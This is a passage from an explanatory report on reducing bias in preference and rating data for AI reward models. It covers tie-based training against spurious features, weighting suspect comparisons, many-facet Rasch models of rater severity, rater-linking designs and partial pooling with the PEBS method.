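| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
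| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models clearly moved closer to people's judgments only for vagueness and jargon. This is partly because the answers in each new pair differ in more than the feature. The answer with the feature was already the worse one, so the model learns to treat the feature as a bad sign rather than as irrelevant. That helps if the model overvalues the feature, but overcorrects if it doesn't.

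The sycophancy result also shows that this method corrects the reward model, not its raters. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often than that even before the extra training. Further reducing the models' preference for sycophancy counts as an error here because the human majority is the standard, but it may have been an improvement if the flattery added nothing of value.

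A purer version of the method uses ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the suspect feature. The developer labels each answer the winner half the time. If a reward model scores the optimistic answer m higher than the other, the average loss is −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], which is 0.81 when m is 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when m is 0. Training on ties therefore pushes the model to score the two answers equally.

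*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why more ordinary comparisons would not have the same effect. A model can learn to reward an irrelevant feature because winning answers have more of it on average, or because it tends to accompany real quality and gets some of the credit. More data from the same source has both problems.

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two answers equally, so Moya and colleagues selected the ties with the largest score gaps. In one test, a small language model learned to recommend hotels from data in which seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated with better hotels. The researchers then tested it on hotels where the correlation was reversed. With 500 selected ties, it chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a similar test with emojis, the figures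 were 68.4% and 59.3%.

The researchers knew that these details were irrelevant because they had written the formula for a hotel's value themselves. With real preference data, someone has to decide which answers are equally good, and the researchers leave open how to do this reliably. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) automates the decision for factual questions by treating two answers as a tie if they state the same fact in different styles. This would be risky where warmth matters, because a reward model that learned to treat a kind and a blunt answer as a tie whenever they gave a patient the same facts about a diagnosis would learn not to reward kindness.

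### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Instead of targeting a particular feature, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of individual choices that look biased. They add a rationality parameter β to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

When β is high, the model expects raters to choose the better answer consistently. When β is 0, it treats their choices as coin flips and learns nothing from them. Developers usually use one value for all the data, but Horter and colleagues set it separately for each choice:

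β = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply β falls. On the larger of their two datasets, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. With these values, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so in practice the formula comes close to either keeping or discarding each choice.

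A language model estimates D from the question and the answer the rater chose. For BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions about errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the detector was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. For CogBias, which has about 30,000 questions, it was the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was right 82% of the time. The 82% figure includes a correction, based on 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, that reversed the detector's scores where it tended to pick the wrong answer as more biased.

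Horter and colleagues used no human raters. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and in the main experiment they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model chose the correct answer on CogBias. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

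| Biased labels for each correct one | Same β for every choice | β set by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, the method reached 49.2% accuracy on BRU, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points higher than the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. The CogBias training changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by only half a percentage point.

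A short calculation shows what the weights have to achieve. Let g be the correct answer's lead in reward, and suppose that one rater chose it, with weight β₁, while three chose the biased answer, each with weight β₂. The loss is:

−log σ(β₁g) − 3 log σ(−β₂g)

The slope of the loss curve at g = 0 is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The curve has a single minimum, which lies at a positive g only if this slope is negative, so the correct answer comes out ahead only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the biased answer would stay ahead. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet the condition, so the correct answer would come out ahead.

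This explains why changing β for the whole dataset didn't help. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values from 0.1 to 1.0, and none changed the three-to-one majority. They also tried setting β by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, but this gave each comparison the same weight whichever answer the rater had chosen, and accuracy on BRU stayed at 9.4%.

The detector must also be accurate enough. Suppose for simplicity that it gives full weight to choices it classifies as correct and none to the rest, and that the reward model learns one general pattern from similar questions. If there are three biased labels for each correct one, and the detector is right on a share a of the questions, the total weight is proportional to a for correct choices and 3(1 − a) for biased ones. The reward model then learns the correct pattern only if a is more than 75%, or 83% if there are five biased labels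 for each correct one. The results by type of bias broadly fit this. The method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β where the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point where it was less than 55% accurate.

Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak detectors. When they added noise to the detector's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, correct adjustments to β were still 1.12 times as large on average as mistaken ones. But they didn't retrain the model with these adjustments, and so small a difference may not be enough to overcome a three-to-one majority.

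It is also unclear how closely the simulation resembles real raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic, directional inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Correction could be harder in the simulation than in real data because its three-to-one majority is much stronger than most measured preferences, such as the 59% of comparisons that the more agreeable answer won in HH-RLHF. It could also be easier because the simulated biases are textbook fallacies with a known correct answer, which probably appear in a language model's training data. A detector looking for undue confidence or flattery might itself be swayed by them, as Tripathi and colleagues' judges were.

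The method can also overrule raters who are right. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer a warm answer for good reasons, but the detector misclassifies their choices as a response to flattery. If their choices get a weight of 0.05 and the other raters' choices get 0.95, the minority counts for almost five times as much in total, and the reward model learns to score the colder answer higher. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and say they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy, but no such experiments establish how warm a chatbot's answer should be.

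## How do psychometric models separate a rater's severity from an output's quality?

A rater's severity cancels out when that rater compares two outputs, but not when different raters score them, so a developer who relies on scores has to estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it. Exam boards have the same problem with markers. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, introduces a collection of papers on the problem and writes that researchers generally consider severity the most widespread and damaging rater effect.

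### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the joint result of several influences, called facets. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version with four terms:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives an output a score of k rather than the score just below. Quality belongs to the output and is latent, meaning nobody observes it directly. Difficulty belongs to the criterion, since high scores may be harder to earn for accuracy than for fluency. Severity belongs to the rater, and the threshold is how hard it is to move up to score k from the score below.

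All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose a rater decides whether an output passes a yes/no criterion, with the difficulty and the single threshold both at 0. A rater of severity 0 passes an output of quality 1 with probability σ(1 − 0), or 73%, while a rater of severity 1 passes it with probability σ(1 − 1), or 50%. Making the criterion 1 logit harder would have the same effect as making the rater 1 logit more severe.

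In the model, a rater's severity matters much more for an output near the borderline than for one that is almost certain to pass, so it does not subtract a fixed number of points from every score. An output of quality 4, for example, passes 98% of the time under the first rater and 95% under the second, more severe rater.

### Estimating severity

Since nobody knows an output's quality, it may seem impossible to tell a severe rater from a rater who was given poor outputs. Two raters who judge the same outputs reveal the difference when they disagree. If their ratings are independent once quality is fixed, the model implies that:

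P(lenient rater passes it, severe rater fails it) / P(lenient rater fails it, severe rater passes it) = exp(gap in severity)

The output's quality appears in both probabilities and cancels when one is divided by the other. If the raters' severities differ by 1 logit, the ratio is about 2.7, so the lenient rater is the one who passed the output in 73% of disagreements, however good or bad the outputs are. A developer who sees a split of 73 to 27 can estimate the gap in severity as log(73/27), or 0.99 logits.

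Adjusting for a rater's estimated severity can change how systems rank. Suppose a rater of severity 1 passes 50% of system A's outputs, and a rater of severity 0 passes 60% of system B's. If outputs from the same system are equally good, A's quality is log(50/50) + 1 = 1.0 and B's is log(60/40) + 0 ≈ 0.4, so A ranks higher even though a smaller share of its outputs passed.

Software estimates quality, severity and difficulty together. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They start every value at zero, calculate how probable the observed ratings would be under those values, and adjust the values step by step to make the ratings more probable. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

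Psychometric models fix the average severity at zero because the ratings do not determine it. Adding 1 to every output's quality and every rater's severity leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A severity of 0 therefore means only that a rater is as severe as the pool's average. The estimates also require enough overlap in the outputs that raters score, because two groups that never score the same outputs have no disagreements to compare.

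### Thresholds and centrality

The model can also represent centrality by giving each rater separate thresholds. The table shows how three raters with severity 0 would score an output of quality 1 as poor, fair or good on a criterion of difficulty 0.

| Thresholds (fair, good) | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 3 | 2% | 87% | 12% |
| −1, 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 1, −1 | 11% | 11% | 79% |

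The first rater shows centrality. An output needs little quality to get a "fair" from this rater and a great deal to get a "good", so most outputs get the middle score. The third rater's thresholds are in reverse order, and this rater rarely uses the middle score.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves on how thresholds reflect centrality, a rater's tendency to avoid high and low scores. They first write that raters with this tendency have thresholds closer together, then that a large standard deviation of the thresholds indicates centrality. A simulation in Wu (2017), *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects*, supports the second statement. With thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 on a four-point scale, 78% of 5,000 simulated scores were in the two middle categories, compared with 37% when all three thresholds were 0 and 8% when they were 2, 0 and −2.

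The simulation also shows that a large standard deviation of the thresholds indicates centrality only if the thresholds are in ascending order. Thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 have the same standard deviation as thresholds of 2, 0 and −2, but the first pattern shows centrality and the second shows the opposite.

Thresholds out of order can also mean that the scale itself works badly. *Rating the Raters* found this when nine AI models rated social media comments for hatefulness. On a question about violence, the five answer options did not work as successive steps. A developer who checked only agreement would have missed this, because the models agreed well with each other (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement).

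### Fit statistics and inconsistent raters

A severity estimate is useful only if the rater's severity is consistent. Fit statistics check this by comparing each rating with the model's prediction. The standardised residual is the difference between the two divided by its predicted standard deviation. The outfit statistic is the average of the squared standardised residuals. The infit statistic gives less weight to ratings that were nearly certain in advance, so a few unexpected ratings of very good or very bad outputs affect it less.

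Suppose the model gives each of 100 outputs a 95% chance of passing. Each failure then has a squared residual of 19, and each pass has a squared residual of 0.05. If the rater fails 5 outputs, as predicted, outfit is 1. If the rater fails 15, outfit is 2.9. Values well above 1 indicate erratic ratings, and values well below 1 indicate ratings that vary less than the model predicts. Cong and colleagues treat values outside 0.5 to 1.5 as a warning.

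A rater whose scores fit the model poorly may still be a good rater. Wu analysed 886 university entrance essays, each marked from 0 to 8 by two of 20 raters. The most severe and most lenient raters differed by 1.35 logits, or more than one point. Wu then used a model that also let raters differ in discrimination, which is how sharply a rater separates good essays from bad ones. The most discriminating rater was also the second most lenient. A highly discriminating rater gives weak essays lower scores than colleagues do and strong essays higher ones, so a check for unusual scores might flag the best rater for retraining.

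### Severity that depends on the output

One severity estimate per rater may also be too simple. *Identifying Annotator Bias* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2020) used a related model to compare two people who had scored computer-generated questions. One gave slightly higher scores than the other for fluency, relevance and lack of ambiguity, but lower scores for variety. Averaging over the criteria would have hidden part of the difference.

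The many-facet model can let a rater's severity vary by criterion or type of output by adding a term for each combination. In *Rating the Raters*, where the raters were nine AI models, this term was significant for 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. It was also significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and the group a comment targeted, and all nine labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected. Reversing the order of the questions roughly halved one model's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer.

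A developer could use extra terms like these to detect content-linked bias in preference data. They would label outputs that are confident or flattering, then estimate how much more each rater favours them than other raters do. Like Bramley's check for comparisons, this method would miss a preference that all the raters share.

### The hierarchical rater model

The many-facet model treats each rating as a fresh piece of evidence. If 20 people score the same essay, it becomes very sure of the writer's ability, although it has evidence from only one essay. The hierarchical rater model avoids this by estimating in two steps. It assumes that each piece of work has an ideal score, which depends on the writer's ability and the difficulty of the task. Each rater then reports the ideal score with some error:

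P(score k) is proportional to exp(−(k − ideal score − bias)² / (2 × spread²))

A rater's bias is how far their scores typically are from the ideal score, and it is negative for a severe rater. Spread is how much the rater's scores vary around their typical value. Suppose an essay's ideal score is 4 out of 5, and a rater has a bias of −1 and a spread of 0.5. This rater has a 79% chance of giving the essay a 3, and an 11% chance each of giving it a 2 or a 4.

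In *The impact of design decisions on measurement accuracy* (2017), Casabianca and Wolfe tested the model on simulated scores for 1,000 test takers. With two tasks per person, the standard error of the ability estimates was about 0.61 logits whether each response had two, four or eight ratings. With eight tasks it fell to about 0.37. By the same reasoning, measuring an AI system's quality more precisely requires rating more of its summaries, because extra ratings of the same ten only show more precisely how good those ten are.

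The correction helped only a little. In one simulation, a fifth of the raters scored about one point too low, and each person completed four tasks, with two ratings per response. The average raw score correlated with true ability at 0.859, and the corrected estimate at 0.875. Raters were assigned at random, which limits how much a severe rater can distort the results. The simulation also favoured the hierarchical model because it used that model to generate the scores.

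### The reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to the ratings OpenAI collected for its study of summaries. The 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, including human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The paper gives 639 as the number of both summaries and articles, but it is more likely the number of articles, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on.

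The agreement figures given earlier, 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for accuracy, are quadratic weighted kappas for the 371 summaries that at least two people rated. Overall quality (0.47) and coverage (0.48) fell in between. These values are low partly because the raters gave so many 7s. Two raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, but kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most scores are the same.

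The model identified the three lenient and three severe raters mentioned earlier. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also had widely spread thresholds for many systems, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish interpret as centrality. This is plausible because rater 10 did not give mostly 7s, as the others did, but some of the threshold estimates came from few ratings.

They then ranked the systems by raw average, by a partial credit model (which has no terms for raters), and by the many-facet model. The table shows the highest-ranked AI models under each method.

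| Method | Leading AI models |
|---|---|
| Raw average | T5, then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries, then one of the same size trained with human feedback |
| Partial credit model | T5, then the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model |
| Many-facet Rasch model | The 6.7-billion and 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback models, then T5 and the model trained on human-written summaries |

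Under the many-facet model, the two human-feedback models also moved ahead of the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them, and that others had looked weak because their raters were harsh or avoided the ends of the scale.

### Can separately fitted scales be compared?

A weakness of the new ranking is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each system. Each fit has its own zero, which the software has to set by some convention, and the paper does not state which one.

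Suppose each fit sets average severity to zero. Raters with true severities of −0.5 and 0.5 score system A, and raters with true severities of 0 and 1 score system B. The estimated severities will be −0.5 and 0.5 in both fits, so the second fit will underestimate the quality of each of B's summaries by 0.5. The correction removes differences between raters of the same system, but not the difference in average severity between the two systems' raters, which made the raw averages unfair.

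If the convention instead sets average quality to zero in every fit, the systems will appear equally good on average, and any real difference in their quality will show up as a difference in their raters' severity. Comparing systems requires something that stays the same across fits, such as the severity of raters who scored both.

There are other reasons to doubt that rater severity explains the new ranking. If most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, a lenient rater would have raised every system's average by a similar amount. The larger human-feedback model had also moved from third to second under the partial credit model, which does not correct for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the raters who scored this model were severe and avoided the ends of the scale. But a shifted zero would produce the same pattern, because it raises the quality of every summary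 and the severity of every rater together.

They tried to fit all the systems in one model with a term for each system, but the model could not be estimated, probably because each summary comes from only one system. Adding 1 to a system's term and subtracting 1 from the quality of all its summaries leaves every prediction unchanged. A simpler solution is to leave out the system term, fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries.

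*Rating the Raters* shows two other ways to connect scales. To compare a scale based on AI ratings with one based on human ratings, it shifted one scale until a question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. To compare the raters, it fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the AI models' severities and thresholds.

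Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so they would have needed a further check to show that even a ranking from a single fit was more accurate than the raw ranking.

### Training a model on corrected scores

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had trained a model on Rasch-corrected scores several years earlier, in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They wanted to measure on a continuous scale how hateful a social media comment is. The scale runs from support for a group, through insults and dehumanisation, to calls for genocide. About 10,000 crowdworkers in the United States rated 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

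Each comment had four raters, who answered ten questions about it, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Every batch also included six reference comments from different parts of the scale. This linked all the raters in a single network and ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments. The researchers used a many-facet model to turn the answers into one score per comment, removing the estimated effect of each rater's severity. They also used it to identify and exclude raters who gave low-quality answers.

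They then trained neural networks to predict the scores of new comments from the text. Some versions first predicted the answers to the ten questions and then converted them into a score, so people can see why a comment scored highly. In some versions, the network also received the rater's severity as an input, so it could attribute part of a rating to the rater instead of attributing all of it to the text.

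Developers could train a reward model similarly, by replacing raw ratings with corrected ones or by giving the model each rater's severity. This would help most where different people scored the outputs. Kennedy and colleagues report that their networks predicted significantly better than Perspective, Google's standard tool for detecting toxic comments. This shows that a network can learn a corrected scale from text, but it doesn't show that the correction made the scale more accurate.

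### Human and AI raters of the same summaries

Cong and colleagues used the many-facet model to measure how much human and AI raters still differ after severity is removed. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 small and medium-sized language models rate the same summaries, then fitted a separate many-facet model to each group of raters.

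The human and AI raters' quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The estimates came from separate fits, but this is less of a problem here than in the OpenAI reanalysis, because moving the zero of one scale doesn't change a correlation. The human and AI raters therefore disagreed about which summaries were better, and correcting for severity can't remove that disagreement.

The human raters are part of the explanation. When Cong and colleagues used only the seven larger language models, the rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight people but 0.69 with the three experts alone. The psychometric model had already adjusted for differences in severity between the crowdworkers and the experts, but the crowdworkers' ratings may have been noisier, or they may have had a different idea of a good summary.

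They also measured how far the ratings of each summary were from the psychometric model's predictions. These residuals show which summaries were hard to rate consistently, and they correlated only weakly between language models and people (0.15 for individual criteria). The language models had more trouble rating consistency, which requires checking the summary against the article, while people had more trouble rating coherence. A developer who uses both kinds of rater may therefore need to check different outputs for each.

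### Does correcting rater errors make ratings more accurate?

Personnel researchers, who study how supervisors rate employees, have raised an objection to this approach. They had long treated leniency, halo and a narrow range of scores as signs of inaccurate ratings. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) tested that assumption by combining ten studies with 1,096 participants. The average correlation between measures of error and measures of accuracy was 0.05, and even the 90th percentile of the estimated distribution was only 0.11. The paper advises against using such errors as indirect evidence of accuracy.

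To measure a rater's accuracy, researchers need to know the right ratings. For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts carefully rated videotapes of people doing two jobs. The experts agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.97, so their average ratings could serve as the true scores for judging other raters.

The relationship is weak partly because a high average may mean that the rater is generous or that the employees are good. Accuracy also has several parts, which *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment* (Wind, 2012) traces to a 1955 paper by Cronbach. They include getting the overall average right and putting people in the right order. A rater who adds one point to every score gets the average wrong but the order right. Correcting a rater's severity fixes the average but cannot improve that rater's ordering of the outputs.

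Training raters to avoid these errors can make their ratings less accurate. Suppose five outputs deserve scores of 6, 6, 7, 5 and 6 out of 7, and a rater gives exactly those scores. A trainer who considers an average of 6 too lenient tells the rater to use the middle of the scale. The rater then gives 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, which looks less lenient, but every score is now two points too low. Bernardin and Pence reported that error training in a 1980 experiment reduced leniency and halo but also made ratings less accurate.

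Frame-of-reference training avoids this problem by teaching what each score means. Trainees rate sample performances, learn what scores experts gave and why, and practise until they apply the same standard. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared error training with training aimed directly at accuracy. In a 1994 review, Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most. Raters can therefore be corrected, but training should aim for the right scores rather than a particular pattern of scores. For AI training, this requires sample outputs with known correct scores.

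Part of the objection is also weaker against the many-facet model, because it compares raters on the same or linked outputs, which keeps good outputs from being mistaken for a generous rater. Wind tested the model's fit statistics on 365 student essays, each scored by 20 raters and by a committee of experts. The fit statistics and measures of agreement gave much the same information about the raters as a direct comparison with the experts' scores. This is encouraging for developers who have no expert scores, but the 20 raters had all passed 14 hours of training in the same scoring rules.

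When most raters miss the same errors, a many-facet model could class the raters who catch them as severe. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. A model fitted to all their judgments together would have treated the researchers as severe raters and adjusted their scores towards those of the crowdworkers.

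## How much data does it take to correct one rater?

About five ratings can be enough to usefully correct one rater's scores on a 0–100 scale, but accurately estimating that rater's leniency takes dozens. The rater must also have scored some of the same outputs as the other raters, or be linked to them through a chain of raters who share outputs.

### Why raters must overlap

*Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Linacre, 2012), a tutorial for the Facets program, gives an example in which New York raters score New York students and California raters score California students. The New York students average 3.5 and the California students average 3.7. The California students may be better, their raters may be more lenient, or both.

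The same problem arises if one group of raters scores one chatbot and another group scores another. An average score of 60 out of 100 could mean that the outputs deserve a 60 and the raters are unbiased, or that the outputs deserve a 70 and the raters score 10 points too low. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not show which is true. *Judging Plans and Facets* explains that an analyst can raise every value in a disconnected group by the same amount without changing how well the model fits. The Facets software still reports a value for everyone, but only comparisons within a group are meaningful.

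If the same few raters always work together, their group has no link to the other raters, even when each output gets the three to five raters that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest. Linacre describes an oral examination in which raters worked in pairs and should have changed partners at each break. Nobody supervised this, and the pairs stayed together. The examination board found out only when it analysed the scores, and had to assume that all the pairs were equally severe. Linacre therefore recommends running the analysis during rating, while organisers can still reassign people.

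Once rating is over, an analyst can assume either that the groups of raters are equally severe on average or that their outputs are equally good on average. Both assumptions fit the ratings equally well. Assuming equal quality is reasonable if the outputs were assigned at random. With 100 outputs per group and a standard deviation of 15 points in quality, two groups' outputs would typically differ in average quality by only about 2 points.

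### Designs that link raters

*Judging Plans and Facets* compares three ways for 12 judges to mark the essays of 32 examinees, who each wrote three.

| Design | How the judges share the essays | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every judge rates every essay | 1,152 |
| Rotating | About two judges rate each essay, in changing combinations | 180 |
| Minimal | One judge rates each essay, and each examinee's three essays go to different judges | 96 |

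In the minimal design, no two judges rate the same essay. The design links judges through the examinees, assuming that each examinee's ability is the same for all three essays. A developer could similarly send different answers from one chatbot to different raters. This saves money but makes the estimates less precise, since a rater who happens to get the chatbot's worst answers will look severe.

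Another option is to link raters in a chain. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first, so the chain formed a ring. Errors accumulate along a long chain. If the estimated gap in leniency between neighbours has a standard error of 1 point, the estimated gap between raters on opposite sides of this ring has a standard error of about 5 points.

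Having every rater score the same few benchmark outputs avoids long chains of comparisons between raters. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000) tested this on a spoken-English exam, where all the raters scored six common tapes in addition to their normal work. Fewer than six tapes were enough to put all the raters on one scale. The links were most stable with tapes of high-scoring speakers and least stable with tapes of low-scoring speakers.

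In the hate-speech data, each rater's batch had 26 comments, including six reference comments that served as benchmarks, so 23% of the work went to linking raters (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*). The full reference set had 70 comments, and according to *Rating the Raters*, more than 200 people labeled each one. The estimates of rater severity had a reliability of 94%, which means about 94% of the variation in them reflected real differences between raters. This figure may be somewhat too high, because misreading one comment could have affected several of a rater's ten answers about it.

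Linacre's rule of thumb for stable estimates is at least 30 ratings per rater and per output, though he adds that far fewer can still be useful. Uto (2020) used simulations in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* to find how many raters and tasks two tests must share before their scores are comparable. Linacre had suggested at least five of each without justifying the number.

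| Size of the new test | Possible ratings that nobody made | Fewest shared raters and tasks, added together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examinees, 10 raters | 0% | 3 |
| 100 examinees, 10 raters | 80% | 6 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 90% | 12 |

In Uto's simulations, tests needed one or two more shared raters and tasks when some of these changed slightly between the tests. AI datasets are often much sparser than any of those simulations. In the hate-speech data, for example, only four of 11,143 raters labelled a typical comment. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that shrinking the shared set affected estimates of raters, which are the estimates that matter here, more than those of examinees or tasks.

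### Partial pooling

Overlap makes it possible to measure a rater's leniency, but a measurement from a few ratings is noisy. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a noise of 20 points, six benchmarks give an estimate with a standard error of about 8. Partial pooling deals with this by blending the rater's own estimate with the average for all raters:

estimate = weight × rater's measured leniency + (1 − weight) × average leniency

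weight = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + sampling variance)

The between-rater variance is how much true leniency varies from rater to rater. The sampling variance is the uncertainty in the estimate of this rater's leniency, which equals the noise variance divided by the number of ratings.

Suppose that true leniency has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that one rater scores outputs an average of 12 points higher than the pool would. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20 points, the sampling variance after four ratings is 20²/4 = 100. The weight on the observed difference is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so the rater's estimated leniency is +6 points. After 16 ratings, the sampling variance is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is +9.6.

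The table also gives the typical (root-mean-square) error left in a rater's scores after each kind of correction. With no correction, it is 10 points.

| Ratings | Weight | Estimate when measured leniency is +12 | Error after subtracting measured leniency | Error after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +2.4 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +6.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 0.80 | +9.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
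| 100 | 0.96 | +11.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With fewer than four ratings, subtracting the full measured leniency adds more error than it removes. Partial pooling always helps on average, but halving the original error takes 12 ratings and reducing it to 2 points takes 96. These figures assume that the analyst knows the two variances and the score the pool would have given each output. If the only comparison is with one other rater, that person's noise and leniency add to the error.

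The weight is the same ratio as the reliability Kennedy and colleagues reported, so partial pooling would barely have changed most of their estimates. Partial pooling matters more for raters who have just joined or who do only a few tasks. It also undercorrects unusual raters. After four ratings, a rater whose true leniency is +12 will, on average, get a correction of only 6 points.

Waiting for more ratings has its own drawback, because a rater's severity can change over hours or days. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) estimates a separate severity for each session but assumes that each is probably close to the previous one. The estimate therefore uses information from the rater's past work, much as partial pooling uses information from other raters.

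### PEBS and the PRISM dataset

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies partial pooling to the ratings used in AI training. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method estimates the between-rater variance from the ratings themselves ("empirical Bayes") and pulls each estimate towards the average ("shrinkage").

Raj's main source of ratings was PRISM, which suits the purpose because it records who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. Participants filled out a survey about their background and preferences, then talked to several AI models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. The dataset focuses on value-laden and culturally controversial topics, and the researchers deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

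Raj first trained a reward model on everyone's choices together, then fitted a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward + offset + noise

The offset is the score that the rater gives an answer with a reward of zero, and the slope is how many points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. A rater with an offset of 50 and a slope of 10 gives about 60 to an answer with a reward of 1 and 70 to one with a reward of 2. A rater with an offset of 70 and a slope of 4 gives the same answers about 74 and 78, so this rater's scores are higher and closer together. PEBS then pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average, using the weight above, and leaves the reward model unchanged.

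The real ratings were close to the worked example. Raj estimated a standard deviation of 10.8 points for the offsets and 23.5 for the noise. The weight on a rater's own offset is then about 0.56 after six ratings, the fewest from any included rater, and 0.97 after 144, the most.

The table shows how well each method predicted ratings that it had not seen from 1,394 PRISM raters.

| Method | Typical error (points) | Change |
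|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately, and partial pooling adds a little more. Correcting only each rater's offset, which is how high that person usually scores, reduced the error by 7.46%, so the offset is the main thing to know about a rater.

The improvement was smaller in harder tests. It was 7.55% when PEBS predicted each rater's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when it predicted ratings from a conversation it had not seen. In the second test, a method that groups users into learned types improved predictions by 8.13%, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

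All these figures measure how well PEBS predicts a rater's ratings, not whether those ratings are accurate. To remove a rater's leniency, a developer would use the line in reverse, subtracting the offset from each rating and dividing by the slope. PRISM has no independent measure of quality for checking whether the corrected ratings are more accurate.

PEBS also left pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's choice higher, unchanged at 68.34%, because a rising line keeps a rater's answers in the same order. The Bradley-Terry loss, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, fell by 5.7%. Nearly all of this drop came from a minority of raters. Raj attributes it to their unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when the same person rates both answers, so their slopes are a more likely cause.

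### When does PEBS start to help?

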